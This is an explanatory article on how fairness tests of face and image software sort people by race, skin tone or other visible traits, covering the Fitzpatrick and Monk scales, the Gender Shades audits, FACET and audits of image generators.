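# Race, Skin Tone and Other Visible Traits as Groups in Computer Vision Fairness Tests

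## Groups in a fairness test and how people are sorted into them

Computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images, is often used on pictures of people, for example to unlock phones, compare travelers with their passport photographs, or search police files for a face. These systems often make more errors on some people than on others. Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured the difference by running the same system on several groups of people and comparing the results. For years the groups were mostly races, sexes and age bands. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, sorted faces by skin tone, meaning how light or dark a person's skin is. Many researchers followed them in grouping people by visible traits instead of race, usually by skin tone.

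Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term disaggregated evaluation for a test that reports a system's performance separately for each group of people. Most tests give one overall figure, which can hide poor performance on a particular group. Their example has 100 test items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. If the system gets every A right and every B wrong, its overall accuracy is 90%, even though it never works for group B. Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *CIFA* (2026), a paper on auditing face analysis, adds that lighting, image quality and pose can combine with a person's group to produce failures that testers miss when they sort by one attribute at a time.

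*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the standard procedure as splitting the test data by group and computing the error rate and its margin of error for each group separately. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the test data faithfully reflect disparities in the world. Differences in performance also need careful interpretation, and Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory because the testers did not control for everything else that differs between groups, such as age, glasses or hairstyle.

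### Four tasks and two kinds of error

Gender classification software labels a photograph of a face "male" or "female". Face verification software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner looks at it. Face identification software compares one photograph with every photograph in a database, which may hold millions. Image generation software makes a picture from a written request. There is no correct face to compare a generated one with, so testers count who appears, such as how many of the people in a hundred pictures of doctors have dark skin.

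Face recognition, which includes verification and identification, works differently from gender classification. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that a classifier has its categories built in, while recognition software contains no list of people. The software finds the face in a photograph, converts it into a string of numbers, and compares that string with the one from another photograph to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. Grother and colleagues complain that critics of face recognition kept citing two studies that had tested gender classification, not recognition.

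Recognition software makes a false match when it scores photographs of two different people above a threshold and treats them as one person. It makes a false non-match when it scores two photographs of the same person below the threshold. Grother (2026) writes in the slides *Face Recognition* that the system's owner sets the threshold to suit a policy. Raising it reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. He notes that Apple puts the chance of a false match on its Face ID at about one in a million.

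Which error does more harm depends on the use. On a phone, a false non-match makes the owner try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a search of police photographs, a false match can lead to a false accusation, a risk NIST stressed when it released the 2019 report. In visa screening, a false non-match can help someone apply under a false name. Police investigators often set the threshold to zero, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, for a person to review. The outcome then depends heavily on the reviewer.

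Nearly all systems apply one threshold to everybody. Many academic studies instead set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false match rate, and then compare false non-match rates. Grother and colleagues object that this hides any difference in false matches. A useful test reports both errors for each group at the threshold the system would use.

### Race labels, skin tone and sets of traits

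A race label puts a person in a category such as Black, white or Asian. A skin tone scale puts a person, or an image of one, on a step between light and dark. A tester can also record several physical traits, such as skin tone, hair texture and the shape of the eyes, nose and lips, and compare errors for each trait or combination of traits. Fairness researchers call a person's observable physical traits the phenotype, a term from biology.

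Barocas and colleagues distinguish social constructs, such as race, from observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Racial categories vary with place and period, but they also affect who is disadvantaged, which is a good reason to test by them. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, list practical drawbacks of racial categories: people can shift from one category to another as definitions change, the categories differ between regions, and a given set may not cover the variation in human faces. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, add an argument for using skin tone. Software that analyzes a photograph can use only what is visible in it, and much of what makes up race is not.

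Grouping people by skin tone partly avoids the difficulties of grouping them by race. But testers often choose skin tone as a proxy for race, and Barocas and colleagues warn that the same difficulties then return. Testers who don't treat it as a proxy avoid those difficulties but can no longer conclude much about race, which may have been the reason for the test.

A set of traits describes a face more fully, but it also divides the test set into smaller groups. Three traits with four values each make 64 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 faces would average about 16 faces per combination. Faces are not evenly distributed, so some combinations would have fewer.

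### Who does the sorting

The same person can be placed in different groups depending on who assigns the label. Self-declared race is the race people state for themselves, such as on a form, and observed race is the race others assign to them, often from appearance alone. For photographs of strangers, researchers mostly use third-party annotation, in which hired workers look at each image and pick a category.

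Official records are less reliable than they look. The mugshots that Grother and colleagues at NIST used came with a race entry, but the visa, immigration and border photographs came only with a country of birth. The team treated country of birth as a reasonable proxy for race in 24 countries that had seen little long-distance immigration. Howard and colleagues point out that a third party had assigned race in one NIST mugshot collection, so the official entries there recorded observed race.

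Software can label millions of images, but in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) identify two weaknesses of this approach. Developers have to train the software on labels from people, and most labeling software has to detect a face before it can label it. If face detection fails more often on one group, more members of that group go unlabeled and are left out of a test meant to protect them. Captions are little help because they rarely mention skin tone.

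Skin tone, unlike race, can also be measured with an instrument. A skin color meter held against the skin gives a reading that does not depend on anyone's opinion. The person has to be present, which rules out almost all photographs on the web.

Schumann and colleagues think the best source of group labels depends on the question. They suggest self-reports for testing how a system treats people who hold a certain identity, and annotators for testing how it handles people who look a certain way. Generated images have to be labeled by annotators, because there is no real person to report an identity or have their skin measured.

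### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The most popular skin tone scale, the Fitzpatrick scale, was created in 1975 to guide ultraviolet treatment. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick needed to choose a first dose for white patients with psoriasis who were also taking a drug that made their skin more sensitive to ultraviolet light. Doses based on hair and eye color had burned some patients. Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019) recount in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment* that he instead asked patients how their skin reacted to 45 to 60 minutes of noon sun in a Boston summer. Type I burned easily and peeled, while type IV showed no burn after a day and a good tan after a week. Types II and III were in between.

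By 1988 the scale had two more steps, type V for brown skin and type VI for black. When Sommers and colleagues interviewed women for their own study, they offered these descriptions:

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Skin | Reaction to sun |
|---|---|---|
| I | very fair | always burns, never tans |
| II | fair | burns easily |
| III | fair | sometimes burns |
| IV | beige-olive | burns minimally |
| V | moderate brown | rarely burns |
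| VI | dark brown or black | never burns |

Adding types V and VI changed what the Fitzpatrick scale measures. Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd (2018), in *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, observe that types I to IV are based on how skin responds to sun, whereas types V and VI are based on skin color or ethnic origin. The questionnaire is unreliable even in its original use, since only two in three people chose the same type when researchers asked them again a few months later.

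Sources also disagree about whether the Fitzpatrick scale has colors. Barrett and colleagues describe it as six color swatches. In *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, a review by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024) found no established color palette for the six types. Their account fits the scale better, because the scale is a questionnaire about sunburn. An annotator who matches a photograph to six brown swatches is therefore using someone's later rendering of the scale. Howard and colleagues go further and say that assigning the types by a different method makes it a different scale.

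The Monk Skin Tone scale was made for judging skin tone by eye. Its designer, the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, studies how skin tone affects the way Americans treat one another, and Google released the scale in 2022. Annotators pick whichever of its ten swatches is closest to the skin of the person in the image. Having ten swatches is a compromise between two older scales. Schumann and colleagues, including Monk, note the complaint that too many of the Fitzpatrick types describe light skin, while a chart by Felix von Luschan has 36 shades, probably more than an annotator can reliably tell apart. Unlike the Fitzpatrick types, the Monk swatches have coordinates in standard color systems, so any laboratory can reproduce them.

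Labeling skin tone is inexact even when the swatches are precisely defined, because a photograph shows only apparent skin tone, which is how light or dark the skin looks in that image. The annotator has to allow for a dim room or a harsh flash before choosing a swatch.

### Lightness and the typology angle

Skin tone can be recorded as numbers instead of swatches. The CIELAB color system, which dates from 1976, describes a color by its lightness, L*, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and by its position on two other scales, a* from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. Human skin usually falls between about 20 and 85 on L*, according to Sommers and colleagues.

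Researchers get L* for skin in two ways. They can average the color of the facial skin pixels in a photograph and convert the result to L*. They can also measure a few square millimeters of skin on the cheekbone with a meter that has its own standard light, as Howard and colleagues did. Both methods give a number on the same 0-to-100 scale, but the number from a photograph also depends on the lighting and the camera.

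Lightness leaves out how yellow the skin is. The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines the two:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

*A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan* credits the ITA to Chardon and colleagues and defines it as the angle, in degrees, of a line on a plot with lightness (L*) on the vertical axis and yellowness (b*) on the horizontal axis. The line runs from the point where L* is 50 and b* is 0 to the color of the skin. The commonly used bands, given in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, are very light (55° and up), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°).

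Yellowness (b*) can strongly affect which group a person falls into. Skin with an L* of 60 and a b* of 10 has an angle of 45°, which is light, but raising b* to 20 lowers the angle to about 27°, which is tan. Below the midpoint of L*, more yellowness moves skin toward a lighter group instead. With L* at 40, a b* of 10 gives −45°, which is dark, and a b* of 20 gives about −27°, which is brown. Two researchers who sort the same people, one by L* and the other by the angle, can therefore get somewhat different groups.

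Measurements also show how coarse the Fitzpatrick types are for darker skin. Sommers and colleagues compared the type that 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan chose for themselves with the lightness (L*) of their inner arms. Lightness accounted for about 60% of the variation in type over the whole sample, but only about 5% among the 180 Black women, 128 of whom had chosen type VI. Del Bino and colleagues similarly report that people of African descent in France and the United States classed as type VI ranged from intermediate to dark when measured by typology angle.

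### Two invented examples

Any grouping a tester picks can hide a gap that another grouping would expose. The figures below are invented to show how. In example A, a tester has 100 people labeled Black and 100 labeled white. In example B, the tester has 100 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin.

| Invented example | Group | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black, lighter skin | 50 | 2 | 4% |
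| A | Black, darker skin | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| A | white | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| B | lighter skin, white | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| B | lighter skin, East Asian | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| B | darker skin | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Sorting by race in example A gives an error rate of 14% for Black people and 2% for white people. The gap is real, but the 14% is an average of two very different rates, 4% for Black people with lighter skin and 24% for those with darker skin. An engineer who saw only the race figures would know that something was wrong but would have no reason to look at skin tone.

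In example B, the system fails for 18% of East Asian people and 2% of white people. Both groups fall in the same skin tone band, so skin tone probably does not explain the gap. A tester who sorts people by skin tone finds a 10% failure rate in each band and passes the system, whereas sorting by race would show the gap.

The obvious fix is to sort people by both race and skin tone, and Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting on combined groups as well as single ones. However, this makes the groups smaller and their error rates less certain. In a group of 50 people, 2 errors are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 13%, and 12 errors with one of about 14% to 37%, using the customary 95% confidence intervals. Even the sixfold difference in example A is therefore only just distinguishable from chance, and dividing those people further by sex and age would soon leave groups too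 small to give useful results. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* describes a model fitted to all the groups together, which can give reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25. This method still requires both a race label and a skin tone label for every face.

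## Audits that sort faces by skin tone

*Gender Shades* grew out of problems that Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had with facial analysis software. One program did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. On the MIT Media Lab's question-and-answer page for the project, she recalls running her profile picture through several demonstrations of such software. Two found no face, and two labeled her male. She wanted to know whether this was peculiar to her face or whether other people would get similar results.

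Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, point out that a NIST report on gender classification had used country of origin to stand in for ethnicity, and that none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another study had reported that ethnicity made no difference, but it had divided people only into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. For *Gender Shades*, one author assigned a Fitzpatrick skin type to each person in two standard collections of test photographs, and found that 79.6% of the 500 people in one and 86.2% of the 2,194 in the other had lighter skin.

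### Why Buolamwini and Gebru set race labels aside

Buolamwini and Gebru accept race labels for some audits, such as tests of software that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. For photographs, they see two problems with race labels. First, people who share a racial category can look very different. Americans who identify as Black, for example, have many skin tones, so a test set of lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how software handles darker-skinned ones. Second, racial categories vary between countries and over time.

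Either problem would be a reason to sort by almost any visible trait, and Buolamwini and Gebru mention eye and nose shape as other candidates. They chose skin because default camera settings expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and a badly exposed photograph loses detail that the software may need. Unlike the other two reasons, this one is a guess about why the software fails, and an audit could in principle prove it wrong.

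Skin type is only "a limited proxy for ethnicity", according to the question-and-answer page. Buolamwini also wanted the most objective measure possible, and she thought skin type was more objective than race. It probably is, but in her study, people still assigned skin type by looking at photographs.

### The parliamentarians and the error rates

For their own test set, Buolamwini and Gebru wanted known people, freely usable photographs, roughly equal numbers of women and men, and a wide range of skin tones. They chose the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and named the set the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. All six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament, with Rwanda first in the world. Women made up 44.6% of the set.

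Three annotators, including the authors, gave each portrait a sex and a Fitzpatrick skin type, and a dermatologist then made the final decision on skin type. The annotators judged sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six skin types into two groups, lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI), because someone judging from a photograph, without a skin color meter or the sunburn questionnaire, can easily be one type off. Choosing countries with skin types near the two ends of the scale also kept the groups distinct. Later researchers have raised more serious doubts about reading Fitzpatrick types from photographs.

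In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They included Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to work better on their own populations. The error rates were:

| Software | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
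|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, and none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Reporting only overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94%, would have hidden this difference. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but well over half of each product's errors.

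The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of "female" labels that were wrong. But the figures only make sense as the share of each group that the software mislabeled. Among the South African portraits, for example, Microsoft's only errors were darker-skinned women labeled male. None of its "female" labels there was wrong, yet the paper gives an error rate of 23.8% for those women.

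### How much of the gap is due to skin tone

The two skin tone groups came mostly from different continents, as the makeup of the benchmark shows.

| Parliament | People | Share with darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 75 | 100% |
| Senegal | 149 | 100% |
| South Africa | 437 | 79.2% |
| Sweden | 349 | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 0% |

About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned people sat in Nordic ones, so comparing the two groups also means comparing two sets of photographs. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, while those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. If the software was less accurate on poor portraits, it would have made more errors on darker-skinned people even if skin tone itself had no effect.

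Buolamwini and Gebru checked for this problem using South Africa, whose parliament had the widest spread of skin types and whose portraits had the most consistent pose and lighting. The same pattern appeared there. Microsoft mislabeled 23.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++ 36.0% and IBM 33.1%, while none of the three mislabeled any lighter-skinned women. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but chance is an unlikely explanation, because a system with Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand probability of labeling all 27 correctly.

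The check mostly rules out differences between the parliaments' photographs as an explanation. It can't separate skin tone from everything else that varies with it in South Africa, where lighter-skinned members of parliament are probably mostly white and darker-skinned members mostly Black. Buolamwini and Gebru write that darker skin alone may not be responsible, because it may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the photographs the companies used to build the software. Later studies examined other facial features directly.

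Skin tone alone also doesn't easily explain the results for men. In the South African portraits, Microsoft's software mislabeled no darker-skinned men and Face++ mislabeled 0.5% of them. If dark skin itself hid details that the software needed, one might expect many errors on these men too. The software may have leaned toward "male" when it was unsure, which would have made it right about darker-skinned men by default and wrong about many darker-skinned women. Cues such as hair length or makeup could also have misled it only with women. The audit examined only the software's outputs, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

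There is therefore strong evidence of a failure on these darker-skinned women, but much weaker evidence that skin tone caused it. The faces also come from six parliaments in Africa and northern Europe, so the result provides almost no information about East Asian, South Asian or Latin American faces.

### From skin tone back to race

Newspapers and campaigners soon described the result as one about race. In the *New York Times* article *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy*, Lohr (2018) wrote that the study measured how the technology works on people of different races. He added that errors increase as skin gets darker, although the study's main comparison was between two broad groups. MIT News, the university's own outlet, described the result only in terms of skin type.

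In a campaign fact sheet, the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, wrote that "face surveillance technology" had misclassified Black women up to 35% of the time while working almost perfectly for white men. This replaced skin tone with race, and it also changed the task, because *Gender Shades* tested software that guesses sex rather than software that identifies people. In another sheet, *Face Surveillance and Racial Bias*, the group wrote that Black women were 35% more likely than white men to be misclassified. IBM's error rates in *Gender Shades* were 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, which is a difference of more than a hundredfold, not 35%.

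The project's own question-and-answer page explains at length why the study did not use ethnicity, but it also uses a racial term when it reports that the software failed for more than one in three "women of color". The page describes some results as little more than 30% correct, although the worst product was right about 65% of the time. *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms*, Abeba Birhane's 2022 commentary in *Nature*, refers to Black faces in its title and dark-skinned faces in its summary.

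Gender Shades grouped faces by skin tone instead of race because skin tone varies so much among Black people, but readers described its results by race anyway. "Black women" is probably a fair description of most of the darker-skinned women in the sample, nearly all of whom sat in the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. But nobody recorded anyone's race, so the study contains no error rate for Black women. The rate for Black women in the United States would be lower than the headline figure if the same software worked well on lighter-skinned Black women, and closer to it if the software relied on features that Black women of all skin tones tend to share. "Women of color" is a worse fit, because the term includes Asian and Latin American women, whom the study hardly covered.

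### The re-audit and the end of some products

In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through newer versions of the three products, and added software from Amazon and from Kairos, a smaller company. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini 2019) reports that overall error rates for the original three products fell by about 6 to 8 percentage points, mostly because they made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

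The companies' newer software did better on the same portraits, which suggests that the portraits contained enough information and that the earlier software had not learned to use it. If poor exposure had destroyed that information, no update could have recovered it. The improvement doesn't show which features the newer versions learned. IBM said that it was using different training data, but adding photographs of darker-skinned people also adds any other traits those people share.

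Amazon and Kairos, which the 2018 audit had not named, did much worse on darker-skinned women.

| Software (August 2018) | Errors on everyone | Errors on darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Public naming probably caused some of the other three companies' improvement, but comparing them with Amazon and Kairos is weak evidence for this. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. Also, less than two months after the researchers sent IBM the first audit's results, IBM replied that it had already been working on its new version for nine months.

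Amazon objected to the test. VentureBeat quoted Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, as arguing that results on facial analysis cannot be used to judge the accuracy of facial recognition. He added that Amazon's own recognition test, on similar portraits of parliamentarians and a million other images, had produced no false matches at the 99% confidence setting the company recommends. Wood was right that the tasks are different, but that does not defend the gender classification feature, which Amazon was also selling.

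The think tank ITIF (2019) accepted that some facial analysis systems were less accurate on darker and female faces but thought the audit exaggerated the problem. Such software usually returns a confidence score with each label, and the auditors counted every wrong label, however low its score. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar test, compared with the 17% or so that Raji and Buolamwini found, because IBM counted only labels with more than 99% confidence.

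Ignoring answers below a confidence cutoff can exclude more people from some groups than from others. In the first audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict cutoff would have left more darker-skinned women without an answer. An audit should report how many people in each group the cutoff excludes, as well as the errors among those who remain.

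Two of the companies later stopped selling this kind of software for general use. In June 2020 IBM's chief executive told members of Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). He also opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that guess gender, age, emotion and several other attributes from a face. New customers lost access immediately and existing ones had until June 30, 2023, though Microsoft kept the features for tools such as Seeing AI, which helps people with disabilities.

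Microsoft's stated reason was that customers could use the software's guesses about gender to stereotype people or deny them services, not that it made too many errors on any group. A gender classifier that works equally well on every skin tone could still be used in these ways.

Amazon kept its gender identification feature and in March 2019 released an update that it said made the feature more accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon launches accuracy enhancements to face analysis features of Rekognition*. AWS Amplify's undated developer page *AWSRekognitionGender* says the software predicts male or female from physical appearance. It warns against using the prediction to decide a person's gender identity and recommends the feature for statistics about large groups.

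Repeating the original audit on current software would now be difficult. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explains in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it no longer distributes the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. It promised to release the outputs of the three companies' software from the 2018 study. Researchers can use those outputs to recheck the arithmetic, but not to relabel the faces by race, hair or face shape.

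### Ten skin tones and a harder task

*Gender Shades* compared two groups on one task. *FACET* (2023), a much larger test set that Meta built for general image software, has 32,000 images of 50,000 people. Annotators drew a box around each person, assigned one of 52 labels such as gardener, nurse or guitarist, and recorded apparent skin tone, hair type, age group and gender presentation, but not race.

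*FACET* labeled skin tone using the ten swatches of the Monk scale. Three annotators looked at each person, and each picked at least two neighboring swatches. The researchers counted how often the annotators chose each swatch instead of forcing a single answer, because an annotator's own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. The annotators came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan.

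Recording more than one skin tone per person shows uncertainty better than a single label does, but it makes the results harder to interpret because the same person counts toward several neighboring tones. The figures for tone 9 and tone 10, for example, partly describe the same people. The annotators also marked the skin tone of 37% of the people as unknown, which excludes them from any comparison by skin tone. This group may well include people in deep shadow or far from the camera, on whom software is also likely to fail. Only 3% of people received the darkest tone from any annotator, compared with 54% for tone 4.

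The researchers then tested Faster R-CNN, an object detection program that had to find each person and draw a box around them. They counted a person as found if the program's box overlapped enough with the annotators' box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| Apparent skin tone (Monk scale) | Found, at least 50% overlap | Found, at least 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
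| 1 (lightest) | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 83.0% |
| 7 | 98.2% | 82.2% |
| 10 (darkest) | 96.5% | 80.4% |

The program found nearly everyone under the looser rule, and the gap between the lightest and darkest tones was about 2 points. Under the stricter rule, the gap grew to 4.6 points. The program usually detected darker-skinned people but placed the box around them less precisely. Performance declined fairly steadily from light to dark across the ten tones, which a comparison of only two groups could not have shown.

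They also split people by hair type, comparing the three lightest skin tones with the three darkest. Scores averaged over looser and stricter overlap rules were 6.6 points higher for lighter-skinned people among those who were bald, and 3.3 points higher among those with coily hair. The gap was only 0.2 points for curly hair and 0.3 for wavy hair. Among people with straight hair, the darker-skinned group scored 0.5 points higher.

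If darker skin alone made people hard to locate, the gap should appear whatever their hair was like. Bald people show more skin, so skin tone may matter more for them, but that wouldn't explain the result for people with coily hair. Other differences could also contribute, since the comparison does not control for setting, pose or the person's size in the picture. *FACET* records more than one physical trait, so a tester can see that the skin tone gap is uneven, but without race labels they cannot check whether the unevenness follows race.

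### Skin tone in generated images

Audits of image generators count who appears in the pictures instead of counting errors. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, February 2026) reports such an audit of two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each prompt asked for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone" and included the word "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 images per prompt from each system, 3,200 in all.

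Balestri measured skin tone with software instead of annotators. His program adjusted each image for contrast and for the color of the light, which it estimated from the background. It then selected the facial skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and found its dominant color. It matched that color to the nearest swatch on the Monk scale, on PERLA (an eleven-step scale from a research project on race in Latin America), and in a set of colors for the six Fitzpatrick types. Another program, DeepFace, estimated the race, gender and age of each face.

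DeepFace labeled 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT Image's as men. GPT Image's gender split depended on wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone". DeepFace labeled about 96% of Gemini's faces and 97% of GPT Image's faces white.

Gemini's faces had darker skin on average than GPT Image's for every request. For "a person", Gemini averaged 5.1 on the ten-step Monk scale and GPT Image averaged 3.5. The skin tone results differ most clearly from the race label results in the number of images. The last row below is an estimate from Balestri's percentages.

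| Out of 1,600 images each | Gemini | GPT Image |
|---|---|---|
| labeled white | 1,535 | 1,550 |
| labeled Black | 0 | 38 |
| labeled Latino | 42 | 6 |
| labeled Middle Eastern | 23 | 0 |
| labeled Asian | 0 | 6 |
| skin matched to Fitzpatrick types IV–VI | about 245 | about 4 |

Gemini produced 245 faces with type IV skin or darker, but DeepFace labeled none of its faces Black. Even if those 245 included every face labeled Latino or Middle Eastern, at least 180 of them were labeled white. GPT Image produced only about four images with skin that dark, yet DeepFace labeled 38 of its faces Black, so at least 34 of the Black-labeled faces counted as lighter-skinned. An auditor who looked only at skin tone would conclude that Gemini showed a much wider range of people than GPT Image.

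Some of this mismatch may come from the measurement tools. DeepFace's race label is a form of observed race, assigned by software, and it can be wrong. Balestri noticed that the women in the images often wore blush and warm-toned makeup, which his program measured as darker skin. Gemini mostly generated women, so makeup may explain part of the darker average skin tone in its images. The two labels could also disagree when both are right, because a tanned white woman in warm light and a light-skinned Black woman can have the same skin color in a picture.

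Which system's skin tones are more varied depends on the scale. Balestri describes Gemini's range as wider, and on PERLA its scores had the wider spread for all four requests. On the Monk scale, GPT Image had the wider spread in his figures for three of the four. The program measured one color per face, and the two scales divide the range of colors differently.

A wide range of skin tones is good evidence that a generator does not give everyone pale skin, but it is poor evidence about which racial groups the generator depicts. A narrow range doesn't prove that a group is absent either. Asian people are the clearest case. DeepFace labeled 6 of the 3,200 faces as Asian, although more than half of the world's population lives in Asia. Many East Asian people have skin about as light as that of many white people, so a generator could leave them out entirely without changing its skin tone results.

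## The argument that race is more than appearance

Most social scientists regard race as a set of categories that governments, courts and ordinary people invented and still apply to one another, partly by looks. Light skin does not make someone East Asian, and these social scientists would say that no other physical trait does either. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) applied this view to software testing. The four researchers, then at Google, objected that fairness studies treated race as a fixed attribute of a person. They argued that institutions produce race and that it exists in the relations between groups.

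### How institutions made the categories

From 1790 until 1952, US law used race to decide which immigrants could become citizens. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes two Supreme Court cases about who counted as white. In 1922 the Court ruled against Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not Caucasian. In 1923 it ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was not white even though he was Caucasian. The Court had changed its test within a year, and a more exact description of either man's face would not have changed the result.

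The census changed its categories too. In 1890 it had separate ones for people with one-quarter and one-eighth Black ancestry. By 1930 it had a single category, Negro, for anyone with any African ancestry, a standard known as the one-drop rule. Before 1960 census takers decided each person's race, mostly by appearance, and from then on people chose their own, so the figures published for "race" no longer measured the same thing.

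Benthall and Haynes explain how racial categories persist. People and institutions give someone a racial label, which affects where that person lives, works and goes to school. Those places offer unequal opportunities, so the groups end up with unequal incomes and schooling. People then take these differences as a sign that the races really are different, and keep using the labels. Benthall and Haynes admit that this account is simplified, but it does explain how an invented category can still do a great deal of damage.

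Racial categories differ between countries, so the race assigned to the same face can change from one to another. *Interactions between genetic admixture, ethnic identity, APOE genotype and dementia prevalence*, a study of dementia in Cuba, quotes a health researcher whom people would label Black in the United States, white in Brazil and "coloured" in South Africa. The researcher expected that after they had lived long enough in any of these countries, their health would come to resemble that of the group people there had assigned them to. A tester could not determine from measurements of the researcher's skin which of the three labels to use.

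### Six records of one person's race

Researchers in one country can also record a person's race in several ways that disagree. The sociologist Wendy Roth sorted these into "dimensions of race." In *The multiple dimensions of race*, Roth (2016) argues that scholars use "race" for several related but distinct variables, and that which one they choose can change how much racial inequality they find. Hanna and colleagues adapted her scheme for fairness research but dropped one dimension, racial ancestry, because geneticists and sociologists have criticized the use of "race" to describe genetic ancestry.

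The table below applies the remaining dimensions to an invented woman, Ana, who has moved from Brazil to the United States. Observed race has two rows because a stranger's first impression can change after a conversation.

| Dimension | How researchers record it | Ana | Suited to studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | an open question | "Brazilian" | voting, friendships, where people choose to live |
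| Self-classification | a fixed list on a form | white | population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | an interviewer's first impression | Black | racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, from interaction | an interviewer's judgment after talking | Hispanic | discrimination at work and in housing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Hispanic | discrimination as people perceive it |
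| Phenotype | ratings or measurements of skin, hair and features | light brown skin, tightly curled hair | discrimination, income gaps, criminal justice |

None of these entries is a clerical error. Ana ticks "white" on American forms because her family counted as white in Brazil. A security guard who follows her around a shop is reacting to a first impression, while a landlord who turns her down on the telephone is reacting to her accent and surname. Her answer on the form would poorly predict how either man behaves, but it might be the right measure for comparing the population with an earlier census.

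The choice also affects the results of a software test. If a phone fails to recognize Ana, a tester who uses annotators' labels counts the failure in the error rate for Black people, and a tester who uses her form counts it in the rate for white people.

Self-declared and observed race usually agree for the largest groups in the United States. The review *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites a large US health survey in which the two matched for 98% of white participants and 96% of Black participants, but only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants. A test that compares only Black and white Americans may therefore give similar results with either label, while one that covers smaller groups or people from several countries may not. Image datasets also contain such mismatches.

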